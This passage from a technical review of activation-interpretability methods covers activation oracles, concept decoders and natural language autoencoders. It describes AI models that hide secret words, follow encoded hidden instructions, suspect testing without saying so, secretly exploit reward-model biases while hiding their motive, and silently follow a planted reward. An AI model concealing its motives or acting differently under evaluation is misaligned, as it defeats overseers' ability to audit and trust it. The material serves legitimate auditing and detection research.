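Three of the tests used models that withhold information. In the first, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it, and the prompts did not contain the word either. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In the second, a model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. In the third, the oracle had to identify the gender a model assumed its user had. The oracle also matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's outputs on two of the three tests. The strongest of those methods had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

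In the fourth test, the oracle's input was the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned copy. It could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as a specialised method that needs separate tuning for each model. The oracles did at least as well as the best alternative on three of the four tests. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and used validation prompts to choose the better one, so the oracles needed much less adaptation than the alternative methods.

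### A list of concepts between activation and answer

An oracle's answer does not show which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by letting the reading model see only a short list of active concepts. An encoder turns each activation a into

a′ = W_emb TopK( W_enc a + b ),

where W_enc scores 32,768 learned directions, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the studied model, answers questions from a′. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer. A separate automated procedure describes each concept in words, and a person can look up which ones were active.

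Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The studied model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads 32 tokens, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 from the encoder's concept lists for the second half of those 32. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the studied model assumes about its user. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA model on kinds of assumption that were not in its training data.

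The restriction still lets through a lot of information, because the decoder receives a separate list for every token. A choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits even without their strengths, and specifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17. A decoder could therefore still recover much of the text. But the list can also leave out information the decoder needs. For one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering a harmful request), removing the restriction more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the jailbreak. The restricted decoder did best on another type, which presents the request as part of a dream. It recognised this type half the time, while every alternative did so less than 30% of the time.

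The lists are most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering when it made this mistake. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects these mistakes, so the association with dates probably does cause them.

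A claim about refusals has weaker support. The decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, a highly active concept was about legal or formal contexts. But that concept's description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so it may be active for many harmless prompts too. The two results also aren't fully independent, because the decoder bases its answers on the same list of concepts.

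### Giving the reading model only the text

Suppose the studied model reads "Italy" and the reading model, asked about the currency, answers "the euro". The studied model may have retrieved that fact, and the reading model may have found it in the activation. Or the activation may contain only "Italy", and the reading model may have supplied the euro from what it learned in training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases. They define privileged information as information that one can get from the studied model's internal states but not by prompting it.

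They first test a simple baseline that gives the reading model the original text and the question but no activations. If the activations add information, performance should drop without them. On the same six kinds of facts that Pan and colleagues used, the text-only baseline averaged 64% with Llama-3.1-8B, the same as a LatentQA model with activations, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on these tests therefore do not show that a reading model finds anything in the activations beyond the text, which greatly weakens Pan and colleagues' argument from accuracy.

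The Patchscopes figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice. The activation is inserted at each layer of the reading model in turn, and the test counts as a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. Someone who doesn't already know the answer would have a different output for every layer and no way to choose between them. With Llama and a single fixed choice of layers, the average success rate was about 10%.

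In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructed text and the question. It answered 64% of questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for the LatentQA model working from the same layer. So these activations preserve the input well enough for a model to answer from the reconstructed text alone. LatentQA could work this way, but the experiment does not prove that it does.

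Li and colleagues also tried reading Llama's activations with a different model, Ministral. This would be a natural way to distinguish the two models' knowledge, but it does not yet work well enough. Even after training on those activations, Ministral averaged only about 8% on the six kinds of facts.

### Giving the two models different facts

Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the studied model on biographies of fictional people. The biographies gave each person's country and favourite food, drink, sport, music and board game. In one version, these attributes fit the person's name, as when someone with a Spanish name comes from a Spanish-speaking country. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The reading model had not seen any of the biographies. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama.

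| What the studied model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, anyone can guess some of the answers from the names. LatentQA's lead over the text-only baseline may partly reflect its training to answer briefly, because only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted. When the attributes are shuffled, the names don't help and accuracy falls sharply. Patchscopes still scores 12%, mainly because of sports and board games, where there are few possible answers and it gets many attempts. The reading model's answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the studied model had learned. When the reading model's own associations conflicted with the studied model's knowledge, it usually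 answered from its own associations.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which only the reading model had been trained on the relevant facts. Li and colleagues trained a reading model on an extended set of invented people. When the studied model had also been trained on them, LatentQA averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When the studied model was an ordinary Llama without that training, the averages were 27% and 37%. Guessing accounts for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But if the reading model were describing the studied model's knowledge, scores should have fallen when that knowledge was absent, and they did not fall for either method.

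These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and most of the questions had short factual answers. They show that, in this setting, a reading model can produce correct, specific answers that don't depend on what the studied model has learned.

### Recovering facts that are not in the prompt

In Activation Oracles, Karvonen and colleagues respond to the paper Li and colleagues had first released three months earlier, in September 2025. They built their own version of the shuffled biographies of 100 people and fine-tuned several models on it. Each prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. They had trained the oracle on the original model's activations, but not on the biographies or on activations from any fine-tuned model.

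For the open-weight models, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, against about 5% for an untrained reading model. Many attributes belonged to only three to five people out of 100, so always giving the same answer would also score about 5%. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, but a larger training mixture made no clear difference for that model. The low scores may be partly due to the studied models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did hardly better than chance on reworded yes/no questions. This suggests that they had learned the facts in a fragile form.

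This is good evidence against the claim that reading models only recover the input. The facts were neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's weights, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must have come from the activations. The secret-word results support the same conclusion, as does an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They added the direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to the activations for the message "Hi.", so the concept could not be recovered by reconstructing the message. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder named the concept much more often than either a LatentQA model or the studied model itself.

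The reply is compatible with the zeros in Li and colleagues' last row. A shuffled fact is a new link between familiar things, such as a name and the game of mancala. The oracle and the studied model already largely share a representation of mancala. But the oracle has no representation of an invented game, and would have to spell out a name it has never seen. Reading models can probably recover new combinations of concepts they share with the studied model, but not concepts they lack.

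Recovering some planted facts also does not show where a particular answer comes from. If 14% of answers are right, the other 86% are wrong but just as fluent. For most real questions, the two models share the relevant knowledge, so the ambiguity about Italy and the euro remains. The most direct control is to give the same oracle the original model's activations for the same prompt. Only answers that change can be due to the fine-tuning. Even then, the studied model might not use a fact that its activation contains. Testing this requires an intervention like the word swaps in the previous section.

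Planted facts may also be unusually easy or hard to read. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning changes a model in only a few ways, while commercial training changes many things at once. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on how the experimenters trained them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that the activation contains, so a failure to find a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

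### Vague and invented answers

Oracles are not trained to express doubt, so they usually give an answer even when they have little information. Some of these answers are confabulations, and others contain almost no information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the LatentQA data, in which questions are often about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them rewards guessing. They instead use the studied model's own written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. With this and several smaller changes, the score on their collection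 of tests, where 0 is chance performance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Doubling the strength of the inserted activation raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description.

Supplying more activations also helps. Asked why Qwen3-8B was about to reverse course in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50 tokens' activations. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when given the full text and the same question. This is one of the few cases where an oracle has beaten the text-only baseline on something researchers had not planted, although 2.10 out of 5 is still a poor score. Some newer oracles receive even more activations. The one in *Training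 Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the studied model at the matching layers of its own network.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to any yes/no question. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, this gave an accuracy of 50%. But the probability of "yes" tended to be higher when the correct answer was "yes", with an AUROC of 0.83. Comparing those probabilities across many inputs is therefore more informative than scoring the yes/no answers.

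For open questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of cases with an answer. The filter removes answers that vary between attempts, so it works less well against the errors that Li and colleagues found. An oracle that associates a name with a particular country may give that country all ten times, whatever the studied model has learned about the person.

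## Testing a description by rebuilding the activation from it

Another way to check a description is to give it to a second model, which rebuilds the activation from the words alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must carry much of the activation's information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use this test to train both the model that writes the description and the one that rebuilds the activation. Unlike an Activation Oracle, their natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions with known answers, so it can learn from activations from any text.

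### The round trip

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the studied model. The verbalizer V receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h replaces one token's starting vector, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned affine map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at h. Training minimises

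L = average of ‖ h − R(z) ‖², with z sampled from V(h).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖ h − h̄ ‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the rebuilt vectors also have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.8 with the originals. Then L is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If h̄ is close to zero, the denominator is 1 and the FVE is 0.6. If the activations all lean in one direction, so that h̄ has length 0.6, the denominator is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and the same cosine gives an FVE of only 0.375.

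A plain copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation as a token, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. Claude received only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation at the cut contains. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from that activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

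The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For the open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four descriptions have errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

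The procedure requires a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes around 500 tokens, so generating one for every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### What a low error leaves open

L doesn't measure whether a description is true, or even whether it is in English. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "France" for every activation that represents Germany, and "Germany" for every activation that represents France. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it would learn the swap and the error would be just as low. Meaningless strings could also give a low error. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start makes the descriptions readable at first, and a penalty for moving too far from the warm-start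 model's word probabilities helps keep them readable.

The verbalizer could also quote the input. The texts are longer than the descriptions, so it cannot quote everything, but a few words may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at those 12 positions. An FVE in the 0.6s may therefore require little more than a rough idea of the last dozen tokens.

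In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested directly whether the descriptions need to be true. They used the released training code on Qwen2.5-7B, but told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start. A language model judged 0.7% of the claims from the NLA with the false warm start true of the text, against 7.6% for the ordinary one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Zhang and Turner did not validate this judge, but agrees that the result suggests reconstruction does not select against false descriptions.

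Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when instructed to lie. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, and it still reached 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, as the swapped countries do, and the reconstructor learns the pattern.

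Reinforcement learning removed wording that was useless for reconstruction. When every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation and took up space in a description of limited length. The same pressure does not apply to false wording that differs from one activation to another.

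Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description is sufficient to identify the activation. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) had independently developed nearly the same method for Qwen3-8B, with a warm start on questions about activations and on predicting nearby text. The results illustrate this point. For 95.7% of 1,000 activations, the rebuilt vector was closer to the original than to any of the others. But the description of an activation from a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles.

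The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. For activations taken at the end of arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions included the right first digit about half the time, while a linear probe recovered it every time. Probes also did better than a language model that read the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. When judging sentiment from the last token, for example, the probe was right 88.5% of the time and the language model was right 72.5% of the time.

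### Looking for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their descriptions carry information in ways people would not notice, such as unusual word choices. They altered finished descriptions and measured how well the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered it more, but these changes also remove ordinary content.

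This is good evidence against a code in the wording or the order, but it does not rule out a code in the meaning. If the reconstructor has learned that "Germany" means France, a French translation with "Allemagne" may work just as well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for such codes in an artificial setting where the truth is known exactly. Verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on, and two natural changes to the training did not prevent it. A released NLA for a Qwen model seemed instead to reconstruct from the gist of its descriptions. That is less deceptive than a private code, but it means that good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the details are correct.

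Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with the active units of sparse autoencoders and generally found strong agreement. The units tend to represent broad concepts, while the descriptions make specific claims, so this agreement, too, mainly supports the descriptions' themes.

### How often the claims are false

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

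Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to repeated claims. This is sensible, but the repetitions are not independent, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all. The reconstructor offers another check, since deleting a true claim from a description raised its reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. However, the difference was too noisy to be of much use for judging any single claim.

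In the original experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Later results on open-weight models look worse. The share of true claims from Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open-weight models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The results may differ because of the models or the judges. Outside researchers can't settle this by repeating the measurement on Claude, because its weights are not public.

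Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. For each NLA, more than 75% of the claims had no support in the text. This figure somewhat overstates how many claims were false, because a correct claim about what the model is planning also counts as unsupported if the text does not state it. But many claims were plainly wrong. Given a text with a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different names, none of them close.

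The same descriptions are informative. A language model that saw only a released NLA's description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An invented name misleads a reader who believes it, but it can still convey that a person's name is about to appear, which helps both the reconstructor and a reader choosing between continuations.

### Changing what the training rewards

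One remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked descriptions against the text and its likely continuations. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that they less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added by steering. When the reward was present throughout training, the NLA avoided errors by producing vague descriptions. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a similar improvement for named entities in one Qwen model, using a reward based only on exact matches in the text.

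These rewards apply only to claims that someone can check against the text, so they don't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for looking at activations. If a description becomes more accurate about the text, readers might also trust its claims about reasoning more than they should.

Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. Squared error rewards a description only if it improves the reconstructor's best single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The correct description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the best guess is the average of the remaining two, which is still (0, 0), so the description earns no reward. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. If the copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal"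 identifies (1, 0) as the right one, so the description earns a reward.

| Studied model | Unsupported claims, released NLA | Unsupported claims, retrained NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the others for most predictions, but for Qwen and Apertus they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of the claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions are still unsupported.

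### Following up a description

Since single claims are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses that they can test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka and long before the reply began. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost no other foreign language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and later found such examples. This is probably the most convincing case in the paper, because the training data are evidence independent of the NLA.

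The reconstructor also allows a causal test. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

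Δ = R(edited) − R(original),

then added it to the real activation at the line break with strength α:

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, perhaps because the reconstruction loses too much information.

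The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of the activation at the end of that line stated that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. Odd answers were more common than after adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit contained no instruction to give an odd number, so the model apparently inferred this from the penalty.

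The original behaviour was fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A reconstructor that has learned how "reward" and "penalty" affect activations might produce a useful steering vector from any description containing either word, even a wrong description. Applying the same edit to the description of an unrelated activation would be a stricter control than a random vector.

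### Suspicions that a model does not express

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic wants to know when Claude suspects this without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

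*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the NLA indicated awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never expressed it in those tests, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website. The grader flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing tests.

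These rates depend on the number of tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, 50 descriptions would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness that appears only briefly. In the blackmail scenario from the section on vocabulary words, the NLA found awareness less often than Opus 4.6 openly expressed it, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

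Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed the prompts in ways that should affect it. They made prompts from eleven tests more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested was equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. But the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and can recognise an exam question. If the activation contains only the question's format, the verbalizer could add "this is a benchmark" on its own, and more realistic wording would also lower the measurement.

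The researchers also steered the model with a vector representing being tested, computed from prompts that did or did not state that a test was under way. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six tests, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The increase shows little more than that the NLA can detect a vector the researchers added. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the unsteered readings depended on something already in the activations. It is still unclear whether that was a belief about the situation or just a resemblance to known tests.

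### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

For a more practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier project had deliberately misaligned. Its training included made-up documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

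According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped when auditors could search all the training data. When auditors could search only the part containing the invented documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditors found.

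The NLA's own training used only generic text, but both of its halves started as copies of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the invented documents. When a description called the chocolate a known bias of reward models, the verbalizer may have drawn on that earlier training instead of the activation. A comparison between layers suggests that the activation contributed. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases, even though all these NLAs started from the same model.

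Using an NLA that has never learned the secret avoids the ambiguity. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA for an original model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions without further training. They gave it the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

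### Comparing descriptions with the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tracked their NLAs on five tasks with known answers. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing chose three properties that Qwen3-8B has trouble stating even when it has the text: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen for each property in 32 ways, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of a few activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for nearly every wording, so the activations seem to contain knowledge that the model doesn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more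 accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A Claude model also wrote the warm-start summaries, which may have taught the NLA to mention such properties.

In another of their tests, the task was to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based tools did not improve on reading the transcript alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

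Longer training made the NLAs worse on two other tests. Their descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period, or a plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Someone training an NLA for auditing should therefore use tests like these instead of the FVE to decide when to stop.

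## Tracing a representation back to the input with gradients

The methods so far pass an activation forwards into a reading model, an image generator or the studied model's own last step, so the result depends partly on what the receiving model has learned. A gradient instead traces the activation back to the input, and computing it requires only the studied model and one input. It marks the pixels or tokens that the activation responds to, but doesn't name what the activation contains.

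### Two questions about a small change

Close to a given input x, the studied model f behaves almost like a matrix. If the input changes by dx, the activation z = f(x) changes by

dz = J dx,

where J is the Jacobian, with one row for each entry of z and one column for each entry of the input.

One can ask which parts of the input most raise the activation's score along a direction v. The score is v·z, and it changes by

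v · (J dx) = (Jᵀv) · dx,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of Jᵀv is the derivative of the score with respect to one pixel, or one entry of a token's vector. A small step along Jᵀv raises the score more than any other step of the same length. A single backward pass computes Jᵀv by starting from v and multiplying by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn, without ever writing out J. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and an activation of 2,048 numbers, J would have about 308 million entries.

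One can also ask for the smallest input change that produces a particular change dz in the activation. The answer is

dx = J⁺ dz,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that don't have one.

The two answers can be very different. Suppose the input has two pixels and

J = ( 1 1 ; 0 0.01 ),

so z₁ responds equally to both pixels and z₂ responds weakly to the second. If we ask both questions about z₂, with v = dz = (0, 1), the answers are

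Jᵀv = (0, 0.01) and J⁺dz = (−100, 100).

Jᵀv shows that only the second pixel affects z₂, but a step in that direction changes z₁ a hundred times as much as z₂. The pseudoinverse gives a step that leaves z₁ unchanged, but this step darkens the first pixel by 100 and brightens the second by 100. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so no photograph contains such pixels, and J would no longer describe the network so far from x.

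Networks respond very weakly to many input changes, so the pseudoinverse often gives such extreme answers, and most methods use Jᵀ instead. Penalising large steps is a compromise. The dx that minimises ‖J dx − dz‖² + 0.01‖dx‖² is about (−0.5, 0.5). Two pixels could change by that much, but the change raises z₂ by only 0.005.

A similar distinction applies to the choice of v. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) builds on a model in which an activation is αs + βd, where s is the direction along which the network encodes the concept, α is the amount of the concept, and βd is unrelated content. A direction w reads off α if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. For example, if s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), then w = (1, −1). Scoring the activation along s instead gives α + β, so the map Jᵀs would also highlight pixels that affect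 only the unrelated content. Therefore v should be w. For the pseudoinverse question, dz should be a multiple of s.

### Three rules for the backward pass

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the plain gradient of a class score as a saliency map. Such maps tend to look noisy. Two early alternatives produced cleaner pictures by changing how the backward pass treats the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero by mapping an input y to max(0, y).

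Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used an earlier design, the deconvolutional network, to trace a trained classifier's activations back to the pixels. Their method sets all but one activation in a layer to zero, then runs the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. Max-pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each small window, so the method records where that value was and sends the signal back there. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLU. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the deconvolutional network's treatment of the ReLU with the gradient's.

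Let R be the signal arriving from the layers above. The plain gradient passes R down if y is positive, deconvolution passes it down if R is positive, and guided backpropagation passes it down only if both are positive. The table shows what each rule passes down.

| Rule | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −1, R = 3 | y = −1, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
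| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients, which removes much of the clutter but can also assign importance to a pixel that has no effect. Suppose a score is max(0, x) − max(0, x), where x is the pixel's value. The score is always 0, and for positive x the plain gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and returns 1.

### Integrated gradients

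Neither alternative solves saturation, where a score has stopped responding to a feature it depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured how common this is in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They multiplied all the pixel values in a photograph by a factor α, and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score of the winning class levelled off before α reached 1 for all thirty randomly chosen photographs, and at around α = 0.2 for most of them. In a photograph of a camera, most pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the high score did not require those parts.

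Integrated gradients therefore add up the gradients along the whole path from a baseline input x′, such as the black image, to the actual input x. Pixel i receives

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)),

where F is the score. These values sum to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the whole rise in the score among the pixels. In the example of the two saturated cues from the first section, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each cue receives 0.5, the same as with DeepLIFT.

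On 150 photographs, blacking out the top 10% of pixels according to integrated gradients lowered the score more than doing the same with plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the altered images are often unnatural, so the score may fall for that reason instead. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black cow.

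### Maps from networks with random weights

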